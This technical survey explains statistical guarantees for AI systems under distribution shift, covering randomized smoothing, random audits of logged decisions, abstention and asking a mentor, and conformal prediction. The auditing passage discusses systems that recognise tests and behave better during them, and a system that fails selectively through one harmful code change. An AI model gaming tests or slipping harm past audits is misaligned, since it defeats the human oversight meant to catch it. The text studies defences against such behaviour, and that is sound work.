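Researchers usually write ε for k, but here ε already stands for the tolerated rate of harm. With k = 0.1, the factor is 1.105. Suppose an insurer knows every other record and thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular patient was harmed. The published figure can raise that estimate to at most 52.5%. The noise has an average size of 10, which matters little if the count is in the thousands but makes a count of 5 useless.

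All the probability in this guarantee comes from the noise. The records are fixed in the calculation, so they do not need to come from any distribution, and the inequality holds for every possible dataset, including strange or maliciously constructed ones.

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, which is a narrower aim than preventing harm. If published results show that a drug is dangerous for smokers, an insurer may raise the premiums of all smokers, including those who were never in the data. NIST also mentions the problem that a software vendor may promise customers that nobody can ever be identified from their database. To help organisations assess such claims, it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

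### Noise that stabilises an output

Attackers can often change an image classifier's answer by altering the image too slightly for people to notice. Lecuyer and colleagues defended against this by applying the mathematics of differential privacy, with small changes to an image replacing changes to a person's record. Their defence, now called randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common answer.

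Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for noise that follows a bell curve. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. When p is above one half, no change to the image smaller than R can alter the smoothed answer, where

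> R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels, whose values run from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could alter one pixel by its full range, or a thousand pixels by about 3% of that range each.

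The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, all the copies that get a different answer lie on the side the attacker moves the image towards. The probability of the original answer then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), where s is the size of the change. In the example, it falls from 99% to 63% when s = 1 and reaches 50% when s = R.

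The theorem assumes nothing about how the classifier works or where the image came from, and it gives a separate guarantee for each image. This is possible because anyone can run the classifier on the same image as often as they like. The hospital sees each patient's reaction only once, which is why a distribution-free guarantee of safety for each single context was impossible there.

Those runs take a lot of computing time. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to estimate p, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They accepted a 0.1% chance that a certified radius was too large. At that error rate, the method can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer. More noise raises that limit but makes the images harder to recognise. At a radius of 1, the method gave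 a certified and correct answer for 37% of images, and its ordinary accuracy was 57%.

Newer methods can do without sampling thousands of noisy copies. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, so the top answer's lead over the others gives a radius within which that answer is certain not to change. Their largest network, with two billion parameters, gave certified and correct answers for 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1 and had an ordinary accuracy of 41%. Both figures are lower than those smoothing achieved in 2019.

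In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) extend smoothing to safety filters that classify a text and an image together. A harmless sentence and a harmless picture can make a dangerous request when combined. Their certificate guarantees that the smoothed filter will keep flagging such a request even if an attacker changes a limited number of words and alters the image by a limited amount. They prove that combining separate certificates for the text and the image is not enough, because the attacker may change both at once.

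All these certificates guarantee that an output is stable, but a stable output can still be wrong. A filter that passes every request has an infinite certified radius but blocks no harmful requests. The 37% figure counts only correct answers, but it is an average over test images with known labels, so applying it to later images requires the usual assumption that they resemble the test images. The certificates also cover only small changes, so they don't cover a request that someone has completely rewritten.

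### Auditing a random sample of decisions

Random numbers can also decide which of a system's actions people check. Suppose the system has logged a million decisions. An auditor picks 3,000 of them at random, examines each one and finds no harm. If 1,000 or more of the million were harmful, the chance of picking none of them would be at most

> 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the decisions were harmful. This is the 3/n rule again, but here it is valid because the auditor sampled the decisions at random, so it requires no assumption about the deployment distribution. The bound holds even if the decisions depend on one another, the users changed every day, and an attacker wrote half the requests.

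An audit also avoids the problem of systems that recognise tests and behave better during them. The auditor picks the sample after the system has acted, so the system cannot behave better only in the cases that will be checked. To pass, it would have to behave well in nearly all cases or hide the harm from the auditor.

For the bound to hold, the log must be complete, nobody may alter it once the draw is known, and the auditor must recognise harm. The last condition may be the hardest to meet when an AI system does work that few people can evaluate. If auditors would overlook half of all harmful decisions, a clean audit of 3,000 decisions supports a bound no lower than 0.2%.

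The bound applies only to the million decisions in the log, and the system could start failing the next day. Any harm from those decisions has also already happened by the time of the audit. If decisions can wait, the auditor can check a sample before any of them take effect. In the earlier example of an AI system that reviews 10,000 software changes, engineers could hold back all the approved changes and check 3,000 of them at random. If they find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that at most eight harmful changes remain.

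That would still be little protection against a system that fails selectively. If exactly one change gives an outsider control of the company's servers, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 30% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the engineers would need to check 9,500 changes, so the system would save them very little work.

### Using labels from deployment

The cases that an auditor has checked can also help to recalibrate the system. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) starts with an old classifier and a small set of labelled examples from the population where the classifier will now be used. The method does not need the old training data, and the shift from that data to the new population can take any form.

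The method splits the new examples at random into two parts. The first part trains an "audit model", which predicts how likely the old classifier is to be right about a case. The second part sets the threshold, as in split conformal prediction. With a target error rate of 10%, the sets of possible answers omit the right one at most 10% of the time on average over the new population.

Ordinary split conformal prediction would give the same average guarantee with the same new labels. The audit model helps the method give larger sets to cases the old classifier is likely to get wrong, which changes how the errors are distributed. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on images from one hospital, then tested it on a mixture in which 10% of the images came from another. With between 200 and 2,000 labelled examples, all the methods met the 10% target for misses on average.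 The ordinary method exceeded that rate on images where the classifier was unreliable, and the audit model reduced the excess.

A second version of the method also gives a guarantee for groups, such as unreliable cases, where the old classifier has at most a 70% chance of being right. Since the audit model can only estimate these chances, it will put some cases in the wrong group. If unreliable cases make up 10% of the population and the audit model misplaces 2% of all cases, the guarantee for the unreliable group falls from 90% to 68%. Zhou and colleagues name the quality of the audit model as their main limitation, because a good one is hard to train with few labels and the method needs separate labels for training and calibration.

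The method assumes nothing about how the new population differs from the old one, but it does assume that the labelled examples and the later cases are exchangeable. Zhou and colleagues take the labels as given. A hospital could get them by having doctors label a random sample of cases from its log. Those cases would be exchangeable with a case picked at random from the rest of the log, so the average guarantee would hold there whatever the log contained. It would extend to next month's patients only if they were exchangeable with those in the log, which random sampling cannot ensure.

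## Refusing to act, or asking for help, in unfamiliar contexts

A system that must always answer cannot be guaranteed to make few errors once conditions have changed. A system that may refuse, leaving a safe default to take over, can avoid every error by refusing everything, so a useful guarantee must also limit refusals. The guarantee cannot limit refusals in deployment, because the system might need to refuse every input there. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a system can make few errors on deployment inputs, wherever they come from, while refusing few inputs of the kind used in testing.

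### Answering only where the candidate rules agree

The system receives n labelled inputs, drawn independently from the testing distribution, and n unlabelled inputs from deployment. The deployment inputs may come from any distribution, or an attacker who has studied the trained classifier may choose each one. The correct labels follow some rule in a known class, and the VC dimension d again measures the complexity of that class.

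The algorithm first trains a classifier on the labelled inputs. It then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with the first on every labelled input but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs. If it finds one, the system refuses every input on which the two disagree. The algorithm repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no more such classifiers.

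Suppose a robot can climb kerbs up to some unknown height. In tests it climbed every kerb up to 8 cm and failed on every kerb of 12 cm or higher. The trained classifier puts the limit at 10 cm, but a limit just above 8 cm fits the tests equally well. If more than a fraction ε of the kerbs in a new city are between those two limits, the robot refuses to climb them.

The error bound follows because the true rule is itself in the class and fits every labelled input. If the classifier were still wrong about more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, counting only those it accepts, the true rule would be a rival and the search would have continued. Each round removes more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The system never refuses a labelled input, since all the rivals agree with the classifier there. A small number of simple rules that spare all n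 labelled inputs are unlikely to exclude many others of the same kind. With probability at least 1 − δ,

> share of ordinary inputs refused ≤ (1/n) × [(2d/ε) × log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)]

The error bound on the given batch of deployment inputs has no such chance of failing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar pair of bounds for future inputs, provided the deployment inputs are drawn independently from one distribution.

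### Counting a robot's refusals

A delivery robot might judge whether each place on its route is safe to enter by comparing a weighted sum of nine measurements with a cut-off. Rules of this form have a VC dimension of 10. The company labels a million places in the robot's home city, and a camera car records a million unlabelled places in a new city. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the robot misjudges at most 10,000 of the new places and refuses at most 4.2% of ordinary ones.

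If the new city is just like the old one, the robot stops at up to 42,000 places. If tram tracks or snow make the measurements unfamiliar at 300,000 of the places, it may stop at all of those too, for a total of up to 342,000. In a city where everything is unfamiliar, it may never move. The guarantee is therefore consistent with the two-worlds argument, which showed that a system must hardly ever act if it cannot tell a safe world from a harmful one.

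The 1% is a share of all places, including those the robot refuses, so the rate among the places it accepts can be higher. With 342,000 refusals, the robot could misjudge up to 1.5% of the places it accepts. If it accepted only 20,000 places, it could misjudge up to half of them.

Lowering ε to 0.1% raises the limit on ordinary refusals to 42%. The company needs ten million places of each kind to bring it back to about 5%. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, in general, no algorithm can avoid this sort of increase in data. The data needed to keep both errors and refusals below ε can grow in proportion to d/ε², compared with roughly d/ε when the data distribution doesn't shift.

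The assumption that the class has limited complexity matters most for large models. The class of rules that weigh a million features has a VC dimension of about a million, so by the formula, matching the robot's original figures would take about 180 billion labelled inputs. The class must also contain the true rule. If the best rule in the class is wrong for a share η of inputs in both settings, no algorithm can guarantee that the rates of errors and ordinary refusals are both below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%.

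The second requirement is a batch of deployment inputs. Without one, an attacker can find a single mistake and repeat it, and each copy looks ordinary on its own. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters. They took one misclassified example of each of eight letters, made 3,000 nearly identical copies, and mixed these with ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing classifier that can abstain but does not use deployment inputs, had an error rate of 77% on this mixture. Its error rate was only 0.8% when it was trained on small letters and tested on a mixture of small and capital letters. A simple version of the new method, which learns to tell training inputs from deployment inputs, made few errors and rarely refused ordinary letters on both mixtures.

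A camera car can collect the batch for fixed features such as kerbs, but the robot must react to the first pedestrian it meets, before it can collect a batch of a million. A daily batch may be good enough for a website that screens images, since moderators can remove an image after it appears.

The third requirement is that the same rule holds in both settings. If black ice makes a place dangerous without changing any of the nine measurements, the robot enters with full confidence. The method would also fail on the hospital's altered tablets, since they look like the old ones.

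The number of refusals worth accepting depends on how much loss each one causes. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) assigns a fixed loss to each refusal. The extra loss due to a shift is then at most that fixed loss multiplied by the statistical distance between the training and deployment distributions. If a stop causes a tenth as much loss as a wrong move, and the distance is 30%, the shift adds at most 3% of the loss from a wrong move per place.

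### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

The search for rivals relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule for any set of labels, a task that is computationally hard even for some very simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, obtain faster algorithms by making a single decision about the whole deployment, either rejecting it or issuing a classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier the system issues has an error rate of at most ε in deployment. They also require the system to accept with probability at least 1 − δ when the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, which rules out a system that always rejects.

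Their main method compares the two samples' moments, which are the averages of the measurements, of their squares and products, and so on up to some degree. If any moment differs noticeably, the system rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled data and classifies by the polynomial's sign.

The proof bounds the true rule between two polynomials, one never above it and one never below it. If the two polynomials are close on average in training, the rule behaves almost like a polynomial there. The squared gap between the polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the data. If those moments match in training and deployment, the gap is small in deployment too, even if the data differ in other ways.

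This approach makes no assumptions about the deployment inputs, but it requires the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. That requirement is easier to meet than an assumption about a new city, because a company has more control over its training data. Certification can still be much slower than learning. For convex regions described by m measurements, known algorithms learn in time that grows roughly as 2^√m, while any certifying algorithm needs time exponential in m.

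The requirement to accept applies only when nothing has shifted, so the system may reject a deployment because of a harmless difference. One new tram line could lead the robot to reject all one million places. The shift detectors in Lee's pandemic study had the same weakness.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show how to turn rejections of whole samples into refusals of single inputs. A rejection means the algorithm has found a difference between the training and deployment samples. They use such differences to divide the inputs into regions, then refuse the regions that contain almost only deployment inputs. The conversion works for any training distribution, and it shows that rejecting whole samples and refusing single inputs are about equally hard to compute.

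It also implies that a fast whole-sample method for weighted-sum rules like the robot's, with no assumptions about the training distribution, would solve another long-standing open problem in learning theory. Letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before deployment avoids this obstacle. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) instead keeps an assumption about the training distribution and filters out individual inputs from an arbitrary deployment distribution.

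Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend the approach to networks that predict a number. Extreme training inputs must be rare enough, and outcomes in deployment must be limited in size or spread. They prove that a limit of this kind is necessary, because a very rare but enormous outcome can dominate the average squared error and cannot be detected from unlabelled inputs.

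When no rule is perfect, all these guarantees include the λ of the domain adaptation bound, which is the lowest sum of training and deployment error rates that any single rule achieves. The usual bound is λ, plus the best error rate in training, plus ε. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the training error term. If one rule is the best in both cities and wrong 1% of the time in each, λ is 2%, and the bound falls from 3% + ε to 2% + ε. But the company still cannot check that λ is 2% without labels from the new city.

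### Asking a mentor

A classifier can refuse to answer, but a robot that has stopped in the street still needs to do something next. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent can ask a mentor, such as a human operator, who shows it what to do in the current situation. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, minus the agent's own chance. If the mentor would succeed with probability 99.9% and the agent succeeds with probability 98%, the regret is 1.9 percentage points. The goal is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

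The key assumption, local generalization, is that a mentor's advice transfers between similar situations. If the agent uses the mentor's action from another situation, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

Asking a mentor for help is not enough on its own. One negative result is that if the share of steps on which the system asks for help approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 100%, even when the inputs are independent draws from a known distribution and the mentor is perfectly safe.

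The proof divides the inputs into many narrow sections and randomly chooses which action is right in each. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and there are 10,000 sections. A wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in at least 9,000 others. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

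The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. A finite VC dimension is sufficient if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary picks each input, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. The agent keeps mistakes rare by giving each candidate policy a weight and lowering it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It asks for help at random now and then. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also asks whenever the current input is far from every earlier one for which the mentor chose the action it is about to take.

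For inputs with m measurements, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds shrink in proportion to

> regret: T^(−1/(2m+1)); share of steps with a question: T^(−1/(4m+2))

With m = 2 and a million steps, the second expression is about 25%, or 250,000 questions. Halving that share takes about 1,000 times as many steps. With m = 10, halving the share takes about four trillion times as many. The theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient without risking catastrophe, but it does not guarantee that a robot with many sensors will do so within a realistic period.

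This agent only has to avoid catastrophe, which a robot could do by never leaving the depot. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds the aim of earning rewards in a world where some actions cannot be undone. In the paper's example, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and an agent with no help and no prior knowledge cannot tell them apart. With a mentor and local generalization, the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of questions both approach zero, even if it never sees the same state twice.

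### Assuming the worst about untried actions

Local generalization requires a useful measure of distance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, do without one by giving the agent prior beliefs about how the world might work. The agent ranks its candidate world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability reaches β. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. The probability that it defers to a mentor depends on how much better the mentor seems likely to do, and it always defers when every plan has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

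Take any event that has never happened, such as the robot setting off a fire alarm. If the set of models is rich enough, it includes one that is identical to the true world except that all rewards stop forever once the alarm sounds. Until then, this model predicts everything as well as the truth does, so the evidence never counts against it relative to the truth. An agent with β close enough to 1 keeps taking it into account and therefore avoids the event. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

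> (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior weight of the true world model and c is the weight of the alarm model relative to it. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a 1% limit requires 1 − β = 10⁻¹¹. Watching the mentor first can help. If this raises the weight of the true model to one half, 1 − β can be 5 × 10⁻⁶.

This guarantee is unusually broad because the designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it. But it applies to harmless new events as well as disasters, so a very pessimistic robot might wait for its mentor to go first down every new street. It also does not protect against repeating a disaster that has already happened.

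Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help approaches zero. They don't show how quickly either happens, and computing the agent's beliefs is intractable except for very simple sets of models. The proof also assumes that the true world is among the agent's candidate models. The Bayesian guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, which blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high, relies on the same assumption.

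### Is stopping safe, and is the mentor?

A bound on errors becomes a bound on harm only if refusing is harmless. If each refusal causes harm with probability r, then

> total harm rate ≤ ε + r × share of inputs refused

The robot in the altered city refuses 34.2% of the time, which gives a total of 1.3% if r = 1% and 4.4% if r = 10%. A robot that stops on a pavement may only be in the way, but one that stops on a tram line may cause a collision. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that wrongly flagging an input can do as much harm as misclassifying it, and that refusals may burden some groups of people more than others.

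Stopping in a motorway lane is an unsafe default. If the car instead asks a remote operator for help and the operator takes five seconds to respond, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time. The car would have to refuse before joining the motorway. To do that, it must predict whether anything unfamiliar will appear before the next exit, which is again a claim about the deployment distribution.

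The mentor needs to be safe too, because regret only compares the agent with the mentor. If a mentor causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 steps on average, its chance of getting through a million steps without one is about one in 22,000. Even an agent that is certain to fail would then have almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Cohen and Hutter's theorem also doesn't cover any event that the mentor causes.

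A mentor who demonstrates actions may be safer than one who watches and intervenes. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who would never stumble into a complicated disaster may still fail to recognise one developing when someone else is acting. However, answering 250,000 questions with one-minute demonstrations would take more than 4,000 hours.

### Can a system recognise what is unfamiliar?

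Engineers often put a detector in front of a model to flag out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. The detector usually has to learn from familiar examples alone, because unfamiliar ones appear only in use. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zhen Fang (2024) gives a condition that a detection problem must meet to be learnable, and proves that in several settings no algorithm can learn to solve it. Fang also argues that some of the conditions behind these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and identifies practical settings where detection is learnable.

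If familiar and unfamiliar streets can produce the same camera image, any judgment about whether that image is familiar will sometimes be wrong. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can be unlearnable even when the two kinds of input never overlap, because a finite sample does not show where the familiar region ends. A street unlike any in the sample may be a rare example of a familiar kind or a new kind. Several of the unlearnable cases become learnable under a looser definition of learnability, but some do not.

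The method of Goldwasser and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it can examine the deployment inputs and doesn't need to decide whether an input is unfamiliar. It abstains only when the rules that fit the evidence give different answers, so the robot can cross an unfamiliar street if all of those rules classify it as safe.

The agent designed by Plaut and colleagues must detect unfamiliar situations, because it asks for help when the nearest relevant example is too far away. They suggest using an existing out-of-distribution score as the distance. The guarantee depends on whether situations with similar scores carry similar risks. For example, a thin chain across a pavement changes very few pixels, so a pixel-based distance would place the blocked path close to familiar clear ones, and a robot would drive into the chain without asking for help.

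## Guarantees for a limited range of changes

No useful guarantee holds under every possible change after testing, but many hold under limited changes. The designer specifies a set of distributions that deployment might follow and proves a bound that holds for every distribution in the set. A larger set covers more changes but makes the system more cautious. The bound is useful only if there is good reason to think the real deployment distribution belongs to the set.

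### Reweighting the test data

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts conformal prediction to covariate shift, where only the mix of patients differs between the old clinic and the new one. The method weights each calibration patient by a likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of that patient's context at the new clinic divided by its frequency at the old one.

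In the dosing example, suppose patients of the tenth kind make up 10% of the old clinic's patients and 50% of the new clinic's. Their ratio is 5, and the ratio for everyone else is 5/9, or about 0.56. If the hospital has 999 calibration patients, 100 of them of the tenth kind, their weights add up to about 1,000. The new patient also gets a weight, and the method treats this patient's unknown score as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score that leaves at most a share ε of the total weight above it.

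With ε = 1%, about 10 units of weight can lie above the threshold. A new patient of the tenth kind takes up 5, which leaves room for one calibration patient of the tenth kind or nine patients of other kinds. Without weights, there would be room for any nine calibration patients.

The proof adapts the earlier argument about ranks. Suppose we see all 1,000 patients in a random order, without knowing which one is new. Without a shift, each is equally likely to be the new patient. With the shift, each patient's chance is proportional to their likelihood ratio, because a patient whose context is five times as common at the new clinic as at the old one is five times as likely to be the new patient as someone whose context is equally common at both. The weighted threshold uses these chances in place of equal ones.

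Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, and created a covariate shift by resampling the test data. Ordinary conformal prediction, aiming for ranges that were right 90% of the time, managed only 82.2%. With the true weights, the figure was 90.8%, but it varied more from trial to trial, because a few heavily weighted cases did much of the work. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative is

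> (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the hospital, this gives about 360 patients out of 999.

The method cannot help with a kind of patient that the old clinic never saw. It also assumes that reactions stay the same. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that nobody can test this assumption without a further condition, because the outcomes at the new clinic are missing. In *Robust Validation* (2020), Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues doubt that covariate shift is any more plausible in practice than other kinds of shift, especially when unrecorded factors affect the outcome.

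### When the ratios are unknown

A hospital rarely knows the likelihood ratios, but it can estimate them from measurements alone by training a classifier to tell old patients from new ones. If the classifier gives a patient a 75% chance of coming from the new clinic, the odds are 3 to 1, and these odds are proportional to the likelihood ratio. In the wing experiment, weights estimated this way gave ranges that were right 91.0% of the time. That was an easy case because each example had only five measurements and the researchers chose the shift, which was smooth.

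If the hospital has to estimate the ratios, it loses its finite-sample guarantee. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* proves that if a method is valid for every covariate shift without using knowledge of the ratios or of how outcomes depend on contexts, its ranges must include any given outcome with probability at least 1 − ε. Their expected length is then infinite when outcomes can take any value. The proof uses an earlier theorem about continuous measurements, which implies that no useful test can detect whether patients with the same context react differently at the two clinics. A method that is valid whenever such patients react alike must therefore also be valid when they react differently, which brings back the problem of arbitrary change.

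*Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) reaches the same conclusion for guarantees with a δ. Both papers instead offer asymptotic guarantees, in which the error rate approaches its target as the data grow but has no firm limit for any particular sample. The error of the first paper's method depends on the product of two estimation errors, one for the ratios and one for the outcomes. If each is 10%, the product is 1%. This makes the method more accurate, but the hospital still has no proven limit on its error rate.

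A finite-sample guarantee is possible if the hospital can put limits on the ratios. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) starts from an interval for each ratio, such as 4 to 6, and constructs prediction sets that allow for every value in the intervals. If the ratios are known exactly, the method uses rejection sampling. It keeps each calibration case with a probability proportional to its ratio, and the remaining cases look like a sample from the new clinic. If the largest ratio is B, about one case in B remains.

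A small group can make B large. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 for one group and 0.99 for everyone else, because the group has grown from 0.05% to about 1% of cases. Any bound that scales with B is then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, although by the rule of thumb above the set has lost only about 17% of its value.

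### Limiting the size of the change

Another way to define the set is to limit how far the deployment distribution may be from the tested one. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any single event. Harm is an event, so if the distance is at most ρ,

> harm rate in deployment ≤ harm rate in testing + ρ

If the harm rate in testing is 0.1% and the distance is 5%, the bound on the harm rate in deployment is 5.1%. This bound is too loose to be useful for rare harms, and even a perfect test record would only lower it to 5%.

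The designer might instead assume that no event is more than B times as likely in deployment as in testing. The harm rate is then at most B times the rate in testing, so if B = 20, a rate of 0.1% in testing could rise to 2% in deployment. More testing does help here, because about 60,000 tests without harm show, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate in testing is below 0.005% and the rate in deployment is therefore below 0.1%. But the assumption excludes anything new, since an event that was impossible in testing must remain impossible in deployment.

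Cauchois and colleagues use a family of measures called f-divergences, which average some function of the likelihood ratio. One of them, the χ² divergence, can be written as the average squared difference between the ratio and 1. If this average is at most V, the harm rate in deployment is at most

> ε + √(V × ε × (1 − ε))

where ε is the harm rate in testing. The table applies all three bounds to two shifts. In the first, patients of the tenth kind grow from 10% to 50% of the total, and the old harm rate is 1%. In the second, a rare group grows from 0.05% to 1.05%, and the old harm rate is 0.1%.

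| Measure of the change | Bound when a common group grows | Bound when a rare group grows |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 41% | 1.1% |
| χ² divergence | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Largest ratio B | 5% | 2.1% |

The true harm rate in the first case is 4.6%, so the bound from B is close and the one from total variation is nearly useless. In the second case, the bound from total variation is the closer of the two. A hospital that knew all three measures could use the lowest bound.

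To keep the error rate at 1% despite a shift, Cauchois and colleagues set a stricter threshold. For the χ² divergence in the first case, V is about 1.8, and the hospital would have to aim for an error rate of one in 18,000 on its old patients. It would need about 18,000 calibration patients just to get a finite threshold.

Someone also has to choose V. Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating plausible amounts of shift from the data, but they call their procedure heuristic. They also cite evidence that shifts are hard to avoid. When Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two standard image collections, the error rates of published classifiers rose by 50% to 100%. Lee's pandemic study showed that past shifts are also a weak guide to the next one.

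All of these measures can take extreme values even when the physical change is trivial. If a new camera makes every image slightly darker, it may produce no images that could have come from the old camera, in which case the total variation distance is 100% and B is infinite. The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far cases have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, assume that images of each class move by at most a distance ρ, that each class stays as common as before, and that the classifier's scores change at a limited rate L as an image changes. They calibrate on unlabelled images from deployment, using the classifier's own answers as labels. The error rate is then at most

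> ε + (the classifier's loss on the old data) + L × ρ

Engineers must supply ρ in advance. They might derive it from the physics of a sensor, but it is unclear what ρ would mean for a conversation.

In their experiments, they added noise to images of handwritten digits and aimed for prediction sets that contained the right digit 80% of the time. Sets calibrated on the original images contained it 72% of the time under mild noise and 24% under the strongest noise in their main results. An improved version of their method reached 90% and 53%, so it also missed the target under the strongest noise.

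### Gradual drift

If conditions change slowly, recent cases are better evidence than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration case a weight that shrinks with age, by a factor r for every step. Suppose the cases are independent, and the total variation distance between the distributions of two cases grows by at most v for every step between them. The error rate for the next case is then at most

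> ε + 2v / (1 − r)

With v = 0.01% and r = 0.99, the drift adds at most 2 percentage points to the error rate. A smaller r reduces this effect by giving old cases less weight, but it also leaves less data for calibration. The threshold is infinite for any ε below 1 − r, however long the record is. With the best choice of r, the lowest error rate that the hospital can guarantee is about 2√(2v), which is 2.8% in this example. To guarantee 1%, it would have to know that the distribution changes by no more than one part in 80,000 from each patient to the next.

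The same weights help the system recover from a sudden change. If the last change was k cases ago, it adds at most rᵏ to the error rate. This gives no protection immediately after the change, but for r = 0.99 the limit falls to 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 0.7 after 500.

Barber and colleagues tested the approach on records of electricity use in Australia. Ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to the target. They argue that choosing good weights usually requires only a rough idea of how conditions change. A rough idea may be enough for good forecasts, but a numerical guarantee needs a value for v. A hospital cannot measure v directly because it sees only one patient from each moment's distribution. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) uses the data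 to determine the weights, but reports that the distances in the resulting bound also cannot be computed from a single stream.

### Testing at randomly chosen sites

A test on 10,000 patients at one hospital says little about other hospitals, because those patients share the same doctors, equipment and local population. Testers can deal with this by treating each hospital as a single draw. If they pick 59 hospitals at random from all those that might use the system, and it passes the test at every one, they can be 95% confident that it would fail at fewer than 5% of the hospitals on the list. If the failure rate were 5% or more, the chance of 59 passes would be at most

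> 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies this approach to teams of robots. Robots on the same mission react to one another, so their errors are not independent. The method therefore scores each mission as a whole, for example by whether at least four of five robots keep track of a target. Errors within a mission can depend on one another in any way, as long as the missions are independent draws from one distribution.

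Cherenson and Panagou also allow for a shift that the system itself causes. After calibration, the robots adopt new safety margins, which change how they move and therefore how large their errors are. Cherenson and Panagou use the equations of motion to calculate an upper limit on how much any mission's error can grow, then add that limit to the threshold. The limit holds only if the equations are right, but it requires no guesses about the outside world.

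Random sampling is easier to check than most assumptions in this section because the testers draw the sample themselves. However, it is hard to get a complete list of sites and access to every site drawn. Hospitals that volunteer for a trial may be better run than those that refuse, and a hospital that opens next year is not on the list.

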